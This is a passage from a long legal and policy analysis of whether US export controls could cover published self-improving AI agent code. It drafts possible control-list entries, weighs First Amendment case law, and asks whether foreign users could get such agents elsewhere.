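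The department cannot use section 1758 to control technology described in section 1702(b) of title 50, IEEPA's list of exemptions, which includes the Berman Amendment. A section 1758 rule on published code would therefore also raise the unsettled question of whether that amendment protects public source code.

Interim controls are quicker but would not have the same effect. Section 1758 allows them, for example "by informing a person that a license is required", but only for technology that the agencies have identified, so the agencies apparently have to make the findings first. Such a notice, known as an is-informed letter, also binds only its recipient, so it could not serve as a general rule.

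BIS could avoid the section 1758 procedure by relying on ECRA's general authority, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes as broad and without an expiration date. BIS could then put a rule into effect on publication and take comments afterwards, as it did in November 2026 with its rule on overseas data centers, which allowed 60 days for comments. This would not resolve the question about the Berman Amendment.

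Only Congress could clearly settle that question by statute. It could take part of the wording from S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill on advanced AI. In the text on Congress.wiki, a developer "deploys" a system by giving others access to it outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". A law written this way would not have to treat posting code on a website as sending it across a border. Congress could add that IEEPA's exemption does not apply, but the law would still be subject to the First Amendment.

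For BIS acting alone, the general authority is the more practical basis. A new act would take longer but would be harder to challenge.

### Three candidate entries

The rule would next need an entry on the Commerce Control List. Agent code is software for computers, so its ECCN would probably begin with 4D, and 4D0XX can serve as a placeholder. BIS often pairs a software entry with a technology entry, but a narrow rule would omit the second because it might cover unpublished explanations of how to build such an agent.

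The entry has to describe the agent code without the model. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold, including "prompts, memory, tools, and control logic". When an agent improves itself with a fixed model, only Σ changes from one generation to the next, and a public repository normally contains only Σ.

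One way to define the code is by its function:

> **4D0XX (function).** Software, including written instructions to an AI model, specially designed to have a model change the code or instructions of the agent running it, or of a copy of that agent, test the changed version, and use the results to choose which versions to change further.

The words "or of a copy" are necessary because an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine creates a modified copy of itself instead of overwriting itself. "Specially designed" is meant to exclude general-purpose tools that someone could use this way.

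BIS could instead define the code by what it measurably achieves:

> **4D0XX (capability).** Agent software that, as supplied or after running its own improvement procedure, has a task success rate at least 20 percentage points higher than that of BIS's reference agent on a test chosen by BIS, when both use the same AI model.

Or the entry could depend on the strength of the model that the code calls:

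> **4D0XX (model level).** Software that lets an AI model write and run code without human approval of each step, and whose supplied settings select a model trained with 10^26 or more operations.

### What each text would cover

Five public programs show how the texts differ. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine are self-improving coding agents. The third is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a 2026 repository in which a coding agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs a short experiment and keeps the change if the result improves. The fourth, mini-swe-agent, is an ordinary agent that Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) used in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* to repair software from public projects. The fifth, Optuna, is a hyperparameter tuner. It tries different values for settings such as a model's learning rate and uses the results to pick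 the next values.

The table shows whether the code matches each description, not whether BIS has jurisdiction over a particular copy. For the two Gödel machines, the capability results compare each machine with the starting agent from its group's own experiments.

| Public code | Function text | Capability text | Model-level text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Caught | Caught on SWE-bench with two Claude models, missed with o3-mini | Unclear, because it depends on how much computation trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
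| Mendel Gödel Machine | Caught | Caught on Polyglot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Missed with that model |
| autoresearch | Missed, because it changes a training script and not its own agent | Missed, because it supplies no agent to test | Missed, because users bring their own agent and model |
| mini-swe-agent | Missed | Possibly caught, if the reference agent is crude | Depends on the model in its settings |
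| Optuna | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The function text best separates self-improving agents from ordinary ones, and a maintainer could usually apply it by reading the repository. But reading the code does not reveal how good the agent is. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* makes the same point about inspecting an agent's changes before testing it. The function text would therefore cover the best system in the field as well as a student's exercise that rewrites one prompt and scores the result.

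It would also miss autoresearch, even though automating model training is closer to what the Sanders and Casar bill describes. BIS could cover it by adding software that uses a model to change "the code that trains an AI model". If BIS also added "or settings", the rule might cover tuners like Optuna, which engineers use for routine work.

The testing condition creates another gap. As its title suggests, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* is about improvement without the usual evaluation of each new version, so code for such a system might fall outside the text. Deleting the condition would close that gap but could bring in ordinary agents that keep notes or write tools for themselves. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds. Adding the script changes the scaffold,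 but it is also sensible programming practice.

A developer could also publish an ordinary coding agent and leave users to write the short loop that runs it on its own files. The sponsors' summary of the superintelligence bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), addresses a similar problem by including systems that "can easily be modified" to have the forbidden capabilities. In an export entry on self-improving agents, that phrase would cover nearly every coding agent, because an agent that can edit code in other repositories can also edit its own code.

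The capability text seems to target danger more closely, but BIS could determine whether the Darwin Gödel Machine needed a license by its choice of model and benchmark. On SWE-bench, the evolved agent's gain is well above the 20-point threshold with either Claude model but only 10 points with o3-mini. In the separate Polyglot run, the gain was 16.5 points, also below the threshold.

If the reference agent solves *b* percent of the tasks, no other agent can gain more than 100 − *b* points. Once a stronger model lets the reference agent solve 81 percent, no agent can reach the 20-point threshold, and the entry covers no code until BIS picks a harder test. Using a fixed score instead of a fixed gain would cover too much code, because stronger models would push ordinary agents over the threshold.

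Testing would also be a burden on maintainers. The draft counts the capabilities that code can reach after running its own improvement procedure, and one such run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. A company could manage that, but a volunteer probably could not, especially since major updates would require another run.

The model-level text is the easiest to avoid, because a maintainer can leave the model's name blank, or name a small model, and let users change a line in the settings. If BIS wrote "capable of use with" a large model, the entry would cover almost every agent, since many can connect to whatever model the user chooses. Requiring the exporter to know that the recipient will use a large model would exclude almost all public code, because the person posting it does not know who will download it.

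A rule with a threshold of 10^26 training operations would also miss the Mendel Gödel Machine's gain of 42.5 points on Polyglot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That model has about 35 billion parameters, so by BIS's formula of six operations per parameter for each piece of training data, its developer would have needed about 480 trillion pieces to reach the threshold.

The function text is the most usable draft, mainly because people can apply it before they post code. Its weakness is that it identifies a method, and the same method may be harmless in one repository and powerful in another.

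### Why a computation threshold fits weights but not agent code

The 2025 AI diffusion framework could use a computation threshold because training computation is a property of a particular set of weights. The number is fixed once training ends, the developer can calculate it from its own records, and only organizations with a great many chips can reach 10^26 operations. It is a rough measure of capability, but models trained with more computation tend to perform better.

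Agent code has no comparable number, because it is short text that may take no AI computation to write. BIS could count the computation that an automated search used to find the code, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from ordinary features that a programmer who knew of them could write by hand. Two identical files could then have very different totals, and BIS could not determine either total from the code.

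Counting the computation behind the model that the agent calls does not work either, because that number describes θ rather than Σ. Replacing θ can greatly change the agent's test score, P(θ, Σ), while Σ stays the same, as the o3-mini and Claude results show. A repository that seems harmless when its author posts it may become much more capable a year later because someone else has released a better model.

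A scaffold that outperforms others with one model can do worse than them with another. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat more structured methods with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' explanation assumes that each set of frozen weights has a ceiling, which rewriting the scaffold can approach but not raise. If so, no number assigned to the scaffold alone could predict how far the whole agent would improve.

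The same paper contains the best argument for some form of control on scaffolds. Current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so a scaffold rewritten between assessments can go unexamined. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would hold the model fixed and add capabilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they did not run it. Even a clear result would be a stronger reason to check agents together with their models than to set a threshold for code.

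### Removing the exclusion for published code

A new ECCN would not affect published code until BIS amended section 734.7. A new paragraph could combine the section's two existing exceptions, naming an ECCN as paragraph (b) does for encryption and covering only machine-ready files posted online, as paragraph (c) does for guns:

> **(d)** Software classified under ECCN 4D0XX remains subject to the EAR when someone posts it on the internet as files that a computer can run with an AI model.

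BIS would also have to change the start of paragraph (a), which in the eCFR makes the general definition subject only to paragraphs (b) and (c). It should put any conditions for posting in one place. BIS split the conditions for encryption between sections 734.7 and 742.15, and the two sections still do not quite agree.

Limiting the paragraph to runnable files would leave books and papers uncontrolled, even if they printed parts of the code. A researcher could still submit an agent to a foreign journal without a license, but would need authorization to post the same files on GitHub when the paper came out.

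The fundamental research provision, section 734.8, would need a matching change because it depends on researchers being free to publish. If they needed a license to post the code, it would be unclear whether they still met that condition. A laboratory might then lose the right to show its work to a foreign student because BIS had not yet approved the release.

BIS could solve this by stating that the new license requirement does not by itself make research non-fundamental. Students and co-authors could then keep working together, and only the public release would need authorization. BIS could instead remove 4D0XX software from section 734.8. That would close one route by which foreigners could get controlled code before publication, but universities would have to check the nationality of everyone on such a project.

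The exclusions for patents and university courses raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If BIS left them unchanged, a professor could teach foreign students from agent code that the professor could not post online. That may be acceptable in a narrow rule, but BIS should choose it deliberately.

### When posting counts as an export

An upload from Ohio to a server in Virginia fits the general definition of an export poorly, because the file leaves the country only when someone abroad downloads it. BIS could fix this by extending its 1996 definition of an export for encryption to 4D0XX, so that an open posting would be an export unless the person posting took adequate precautions.

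The rule would then have to define adequate precautions. A website can block most foreign internet addresses, but this does not prevent a deemed export, such as a foreign citizen reading the source code in Chicago. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, and the maintainers of a public repository know even less about who downloads it. Unless BIS accepted location checks alone, the only safe precaution would be to keep the repository private.

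The rule should also say who the exporter is. A public project may have an author who writes the code, a maintainer who approves it, a company that hosts it and thousands of users who copy it. ECRA's penalty provision makes it unlawful to "cause or aid" a violation, or even to "permit" one. Without a clearer rule, a hosting company might remove any repository that mentions self-improvement.

In AGORA's copy of the AI diffusion framework, BIS warned cloud companies that helping certain foreign customers train a controlled model could count as aiding an unlicensed export, and told them to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. A cloud company has relatively few customers training models of that size, but a code host under a similar duty would have to ask about a vast number of small text files.

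A workable rule would treat the person who first posts the code as the exporter and exempt the host unless it knew the posting was unlawful. People who only download or copy an authorized posting would not need their own authorization.

### A license, a license exception or a notice

The strictest option is to require an individual license for each release. Export licenses normally concern a known recipient, destination and use, but anyone can download a public posting, so BIS could not approve a release for Germany and refuse it for China. If BIS presumed that exports to China should be denied, as it has for other sensitive items, it would refuse nearly every public release. It would need a separate policy for public postings, under which it weighed the benefit to everyone against the danger from the worst likely user.

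A license exception would be less restrictive. BIS could copy its 2000 arrangement for published encryption source code, which required only an emailed notice for open posting. Under that arrangement, sending the code directly to a barred person could still be a violation.

This option would be harder to adopt under section 1758, which normally requires a license for exports to countries under an arms embargo. The section allows "regulatory exceptions", so BIS could probably write one for open postings. A challenger might argue that the exception defeats the minimum Congress set, since anyone in China could use the posted code. BIS would not have this problem under ECRA's general authority.

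The lightest option is to require only a notice, as BIS now does for published encryption source code with non-standard cryptography. Once the author had emailed the notice, the code would be outside the EAR. The government would get a list of self-improving agents, although it could find many of them by searching GitHub.

A notice would be more useful if it arrived before the release, perhaps by 30 days, so that officials could test the agent with current models. But the author could not publish during that time. If officials could extend the wait or stop the release, the notice requirement would in effect be a license requirement.

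Updates are also a problem, because a self-improving agent may produce dozens of versions in one run, and its author cannot reasonably send an email or apply for a license for each. A license could instead cover a project and the versions it generates, much as an encryption notice covers a web address rather than each version posted there.

A license exception with a notice is the best fit if the aim is to learn what people are publishing. It would put little burden on authors and leave BIS some power over direct transfers. Only the individual license is designed to stop foreigners from getting the code, and it may not succeed.

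### Contributors, foreign copies and older code

Public projects often have contributors in several countries. A contributor in Berlin who sends a patch to an American project is not exporting anything from the United States, but once the patch is on a server in Virginia, that copy is subject to the EAR, which cover everything in the United States. If the project is private, the maintainer might need a license to send the contributor a new version that includes the patch.

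An authorization to post should therefore cover the ordinary work that follows, such as answering users' questions and reviewing patches. The 2000 encryption rule allowed such work for posted source code.

Copies abroad are harder to deal with. American code stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so the rule could cover a German user who passes it to someone in China. If a foreign programmer builds the code into a larger program, the usual 25 percent test for American content works badly because free software has no price. BIS could drop that threshold for this entry, but then one controlled American file might bring an entire Japanese project under US law.

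The rule would mostly not cover code written wholly abroad. The AI diffusion framework covered foreign model weights on the basis of the American chips used to train them, but a person can write agent code on any laptop, without such chips. BIS could claim jurisdiction over copies on American servers, but it would have little basis for controlling the originals.

An American agent running in Munich might also rewrite most of its own code, and it is unclear whether the result would be an American program or a German one. The diffusion framework dealt with a similar problem for foreign-made weights by covering versions that someone had fine-tuned or otherwise modified. A new rule could likewise cover any version that controlled software produces by changing itself, although tracing a version back to the original would become difficult after a few rounds of changes.

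BIS would also have to decide what to do about code that was public before the rule. The draft of paragraph (d) would cover that code because it has no cutoff based on when someone posted the files. An author could take down the original repository but could not recall the copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) makes the same point about weights, which developers no longer control after publication. A grace period like the one in the November data center rule would not help, because an author, unlike a data center operator, cannot cut off someone who already has the files.

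It would be better to exclude code that was public before the rule took effect and to let people keep copying it. The rule would still need a test for which updates to cover. The diffusion framework measured changes to open models by the amount of extra training, but the number of edited lines is a poor measure of an agent's improvement, because one line may matter more than a thousand others. BIS could exclude any new version that performs no better than an agent already public, but maintainers would then have to run the expensive comparisons that the capability text requires. It would be simpler to exclude an old project unless an update added a self-improvement loop it did not have before.

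## Would such a rule survive a First Amendment challenge?

No court has ruled on an export control on agent code, because the government has never imposed one. Judges would have to work from conflicting cases about encryption programs, DVD copying and gun files. They would probably strike down a rule that required a license before anyone could post self-improving agent code, if BIS handled applications in its usual way, but they would probably uphold a requirement to email BIS a notice.

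### Is agent code speech?

A court would first ask whether the First Amendment applies at all, a question lawyers call "coverage". Without coverage, the government needs hardly any reason for the restriction. A speaker who has coverage can still lose if the government's reason is good enough.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger* decision extends First Amendment coverage to all source code. The Second Circuit separated what code tells people from what it does in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, and a federal copyright statute banned distributing such tools. The court accepted that source code and even object code can be speech when one programmer uses them to inform another. But it ruled against Corley, holding that the statute applied to the program only because it could make a computer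 decrypt a film, and that this capability was not speech.

A 2026 ruling is less favorable to developers. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, and Defense Distributed sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a Third Circuit panel held that the First Amendment can cover code, but only if the challenger shows that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Under the ruling, the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

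Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of source code to a musical score. She reasoned that playing or composing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task without expressing anything. She thought code was closer to navigation charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as products. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint contained too few facts about how people used the gun files to express ideas, and it had turned down the trial judge's offer to let it add more. The panel did not decide that the files were purely functional.

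The law therefore differs by region. A developer in Ohio can rely on *Junger*, while one in Pennsylvania has to prove expressive use. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to resolve this split. According to the petition, the Sixth Circuit considers a program's function when it decides how far the government may regulate, while the Third Circuit considers it before deciding whether the First Amendment applies. The Supreme Court's docket for the case, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey's response was due on September 11.

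A research group that publishes a self-improving agent could probably meet even the Third Circuit's test if it put the evidence in its complaint. Researchers read each other's agent code, criticize it and build on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements, such as viewing a file by line numbers, are ideas that a programmer can learn by reading the code and use elsewhere. A company that posts an agent only for customers to install would have a weaker record.

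Code that a model wrote is a harder case. One run of a self-improving agent can produce dozens of versions that no person has written or read. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a model, but not the model as a speaker with its own rights. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies instead on the audience's right to receive ideas "regardless of source". On that theory, it would not matter who wrote the code. But the Third Circuit's test still requires someone to be communicating an idea, and it is hard to say what idea an unread archive communicates. A researcher who picks out the best version and explains the change has a much stronger claim to protection.

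### Instructions in plain English

Agent repositories also contain prompts, which can be plain English instructions such as "read the log, find out why the last attempt failed and suggest one change". A judge who doubts that Python code is speech may find it harder to doubt that such a prompt is.

The Second Circuit considered a similar question, though, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000). A company sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and it expected them to obey without using their own judgment. The court held that commands used this way were not protected speech, even though they were in words and went to a person instead of a computer chip. *Corley* built on that decision. A prompt that only a model ever follows could also be unprotected.

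People also study other developers' published prompts to learn how to direct a model, and to that extent a prompt resembles the communication between programmers that *Corley* treated as speech. BIS could avoid some of the difficulty by leaving prompts out of the entry, but the entry would then no longer cover a self-improvement procedure that a developer moved from the Python files into a page of English instructions.

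### Content or function?

If the First Amendment covers the code, the court must then decide how closely to examine the rule. A rule that restricts speech because of its content gets strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. The government usually fails that test. A rule whose purpose is unrelated to the ideas expressed gets intermediate scrutiny under *O'Brien*. *Junger* and *Corley* both favored the intermediate test.

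The government would say that the function-based entry describes what software makes a computer do. The rule would not cover an essay for or against self-improving AI. The challenger could reply with *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if it singles out speech by topic, and warned that a law that defines speech by its "function or purpose" can be content-based too, in a subtler way. The Court narrowed that warning in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), holding that such a definition is not always content-based, and that a rule is not content-based merely because an official has to read the speech to apply it.

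Both of those cases were about signs, whose "function" is to tell people something, such as the way to a church service. It helps the government that an agent's function is instead to edit files and run tests.

The deemed export rule weakens the government's First Amendment defense. BIS treats showing source code to a foreign engineer in Chicago as an export because the engineer may learn from it, which makes the code sound like information. If officials justified the new entry by saying that Chinese researchers must not learn the technique, they would be restricting the code for what it teaches, and strict scrutiny would be hard to avoid. BIS would want to justify the entry by the software's function alone, as President Clinton's 1996 encryption order did, and would have to keep its other explanations consistent with that.

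Some commentators would apply strict scrutiny anyway. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court said the traditional protection for editors' choices extends to social media companies' decisions about what to show. That argument is about models that produce language for the public, and it fits less well with scaffolding whose main output is a repaired program. For agent code, intermediate scrutiny is more likely, provided that the rule does not restrict papers and explanations.

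### What a license to publish would need

The Supreme Court is much more suspicious of a rule that stops speech in advance than of one that punishes it afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, a government ban on publishing something, from an "administrative" one, a licensing system. The government can justify a classic restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. It failed to meet that kind of standard in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would be a classic restraint, but that a requirement to get approval before releasing a model would be administrative and probably lawful.

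If BIS required an export license to post agent code and presumed that it should deny every application, as it often does for exports to China, the requirement would amount to a ban on publishing, and a court might well apply the harder test.

Even an administrative system needs safeguards. Besides the short deadline and prompt court review that the *Bernstein* panel found missing, *Freedman* requires the censor to go to court and prove that the speech is unprotected. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in parks, the Court held that a content-neutral permit system does not need all of these safeguards, but it does need standards clear enough for officials to apply, and a court must be able to review the result.

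The dispute over content and function also affects which procedural safeguards BIS would need. If a court thought the agent rule was aimed at content, BIS would need the full *Freedman* procedure. Otherwise, definite criteria and effective court review might be enough, but BIS's ordinary licensing system arguably has neither. BIS still uses the standard for encryption licenses that the *Bernstein* panel found almost meaningless in an opinion later withdrawn, and ECRA limits court review.

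BIS could fix part of this itself by basing its criteria on test results, such as whether the agent lets a widely available model break into a standard set of protected systems. It could also give officials 30 days to decide and let the author post the code if they missed the deadline. But BIS cannot amend ECRA, so either Congress would have to provide a prompt hearing or the government would have to take each refusal to court itself, as *Freedman* originally required.

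### The government's best case

The government would start with the evidence that agent files have a practical effect when run. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved agent still beat the starting agent when Zhang and colleagues connected both to other models. A user can get that improvement by running the files without reading them. The government could also compare agent files to malware, citing Krause, who wrote that a law against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware is not automatically unconstitutional just because programmers wrote them.

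National security is also one of the weightiest interests the government can claim, and judges often defer to the other branches on it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even in peaceful methods such as petitioning the United Nations. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and gave considerable weight to the government's prediction of what China might do with users' data. Cremean likewise argues that courts will uphold agencies' decisions on exports.

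The government could add that the rule leaves other channels open, since researchers could still publish papers, give talks and print code listings. It could also argue, as the Fifth Circuit said of gun files in 2016, that posting a file online can't be undone.

These precedents support some export controls better than others. The Court in *Humanitarian Law Project* stressed that the ban covered only help given to the terrorist groups or coordinated with them, and that people remained free to speak independently. A programmer who privately adapts an agent for a Chinese military laboratory resembles the people covered by that ban, while one who posts the same agent publicly is speaking independently. The TikTok law did not require anyone to get permission before publishing, so it offers little help with the licensing problem.

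### The developer's best case

An author cannot reliably tell which visitors to a public website are foreign, so an author without a license might have to withhold the code from everyone, including American students and researchers. A court would therefore have to count the loss to the American audience as part of the rule's burden. BIS could instead tell authors to check each reader's citizenship, but that might deter Americans from reading the code. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, because having to ask the government for it would deter people.

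The rule is also broad because the function-based entry covers even a simple homework exercise. A teacher would need permission to post the exercise on a course website, as Peter Junger did for his encryption programs. The government would struggle to show that the exercise threatens anyone.

A developer could ask the court to strike down the whole rule as overbroad, arguing that too many of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. *Moody* made such challenges harder, because courts now have to assess the full range of a law's applications before striking it down. A careful plaintiff would also bring a narrower claim about their own repository. A teacher or a university laboratory would make a better plaintiff than a company selling hacking services.

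The developer's remaining argument is that the rule would accomplish little, which would count against the rule under *Junger*'s version of intermediate scrutiny. Foreign groups have already published agents such as the Mendel Gödel Machine. The NTIA wrote of model weights that if other countries able to build powerful models do not restrict them too, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy".

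This argument is strong against controlling code that is already public, but weaker against controlling a new agent. The government does not have to solve an entire problem at once, and a court could believe that an unreleased American agent is better than anything available abroad. The outcome might depend on whether officials could produce test results to prove it. If they offered only a general warning about self-improving AI, a judge following *Junger* could call the harm conjectural, though a judge following *Karn* would not ask for the evidence.

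### A license, a notice and a narrow rule

A rule requiring an individual license for every release is the most likely to fail. The developer could argue both prior restraint and overbreadth, and BIS's usual procedure lacks the safeguards. The government would have a fair chance of winning if Congress supplied deadlines and a hearing, and officials used the power only against agents that had shown a dangerous ability in tests. Such a system would be much slower and more expensive to run than ordinary export licensing.

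A notice sent on the day of posting is much easier to defend, because it takes the developer only a few minutes to email and no official can block the release. The developer could object that the government should not keep a register of people who write a certain kind of program, or that the rule ends anonymous publication, which the Supreme Court has protected for political leaflets. BIS could meet the second objection by asking only for a web address. No court has ruled on the merits of the similar notice for encryption code, although Bernstein's amended complaint attacked the rules that remained after 2000. Requiring notice 30 days before release would delay speech, and BIS would have to justify the delay.

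The narrow rule would require a license only for ready-to-run files posted online, as BIS does for gun files. It would also help answer a vagueness challenge, which claims that people cannot tell what a law forbids. Krause rejected that claim about the New Jersey statute because the statute named a limited class of files and depended on what they could make a printer do, a factual question that courts can decide. An entry that described agent code as precisely would probably survive a vagueness challenge too.

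Agent code is harder than gun files to separate into expressive and functional versions. Developers write most of it in Python, and the file a colleague reads is the same file the computer runs. A rule on runnable code would therefore cover the text that programmers most want to discuss. The government can argue that this text is itself a functional device, and the developer can argue that the rule bans text.

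Letting authors publish printed listings would reduce the burden, as it did in the 1990s. But readers can now copy code out of a PDF in moments, so a judge might conclude that the exemption protects free speech but defeats the rule's purpose. A narrow definition would mean fewer people need a license, but it wouldn't improve the procedure for getting one, so the *Freedman* problem would remain. The government would be safest combining a narrow definition with a notice.

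### How weights compare with agent code

Most of the recent debate has been about model weights. When the Commerce Department was considering controls on them, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others cited the source code cases and warned that courts might find a First Amendment problem. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that those cases do not apply, because people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights are billions of numbers that determine what a machine calculates and that even an expert cannot read. The paper illustrates this with a toy model's short program, which anyone who knows a little Python can follow, and the list of numbers that make up its weights, which nobody can.

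One objection is that weights are scientific data, which is also unreadable in raw form. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not as a description of the world. He concedes that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game by banning its object code. He also concedes that someone might post weights as a protest, in which case the First Amendment would apply but the government could still win under the intermediate test.

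Mark and Scher agree that weights are probably unprotected, while the algorithms used to train and run models probably are protected. They consider model software in general a gray area, but think its readable parts have a stronger claim to protection. Barthold, by contrast, argues that a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's outputs are hard to regard as messages from one human to another, because a model may express opinions that nobody at the company holds. It still accepts that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

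Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections built in regardless. This is sensible because, if a court later held that weights were speech, a system with clear criteria and quick court review might survive, while one without them would probably be struck down. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

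A rule on agent code would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a rule on model weights, because agent code has a stronger claim to be speech. People can read it, it often comes with a paper, and it is partly written in English. Even Rozenshtein contrasts weights with "human-readable source code". The government would also have more trouble proving harm, since the danger depends on which model people connect to the code. The rule would burden students and volunteers, whereas the companies affected by a rule on frontier weights would be few, large and equipped with lawyers.

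The First Amendment argument is in one respect stronger for model weights than for agent code. A chatbot's weights let people ask questions and get answers, so the rights of listeners and users are directly involved. A coding agent mostly edits files, so theories about AI outputs help its author less, and the author has to rely on what programmers learn from the code itself.

### What a developer could ask a court to decide

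ECRA exempts rules issued under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer generally could not argue that BIS had ignored the evidence, failed to explain itself or refused to take comments. That removes the easiest way to win, because judges would often rather send a badly reasoned rule back to the agency than decide whether it is unconstitutional.

Courts should still be able to hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a fired CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear if it wants to stop courts from hearing such claims. Judge Richey followed the same principle in *Karn*. A developer would do best to sue the responsible officials and ask the court to stop them from acting unconstitutionally, because the government's general consent to suits over agency action does not extend to ECRA.

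A developer could also claim that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but this is difficult without the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass" and said that it requires an agency to have acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. The Berman Amendment's protection for informational materials might be such a prohibition, if ECRA makes it binding on BIS. The Harvard Law Review essay says that this protection and the exclusion for published software both "codify First Amendment values". But the government could point to the unsettled wording about items "otherwise controlled", and it is hard to base this kind of claim on an ambiguous statute.

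Mark and Scher raise a broader objection to new AI licensing based on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. The objection is weaker against a narrow export entry than against a general system for approving AI releases, because ECRA plainly lets BIS control software.

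Finally, a developer could post the code without a license and raise the First Amendment as a defense if the government prosecuted. Few people would choose this, because a willful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison. Most would sue first and ask for a preliminary injunction, but a court that followed the Fifth Circuit's 2016 reasoning might refuse one because posted code cannot be recalled. The delay could matter more than the final judgment, because by the time the court ruled, the agent might be obsolete, or BIS might have relaxed the rule and asked the court to dismiss the case as moot.

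## Could an export rule keep public agent code from foreign users?

An export rule could not take public agent code away from foreign users who already have it, and it would probably only delay their access to new code. Export controls are meant to deny adversaries a capability or slow them down, so the rule's value depends on what foreign users could get elsewhere during the delay.

### What foreign users already have

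Export officials call this issue "foreign availability". The usual test is whether people in the target country can get something of comparable quality from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. If BIS finds that they can, it may relax the control. After such an assessment, BIS made certain plasma etching machines, which are used to make chips, eligible for a license exception, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). BIS also has an office that assesses foreign availability for technologies identified under section 1758 of ECRA, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division*.

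Quantity hardly matters for software, because one copy can supply everyone. Quality is harder to judge, since an agent's performance depends on the model it uses.

Nobody appears to have counted public self-improving agents by country, so the evidence comes from a few well-documented systems. Groups in Canada, Saudi Arabia and China published several of them. A programmer in Shanghai can combine the Mendel Gödel Machine's code with the Chinese model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to get a capable self-improving agent that uses no American model. If BIS acted against the copy on GitHub, an American site, the authors could post another elsewhere in minutes.

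The models are available abroad too. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. It also cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A foreign user limited to open weights would therefore have a somewhat weaker but still recent agent.

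This supply could shrink. In a July speech, Chinese leader Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. If China restricted new releases, foreign availability would be a weaker objection to an American rule, though people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

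### Why code is harder to hold back than weights

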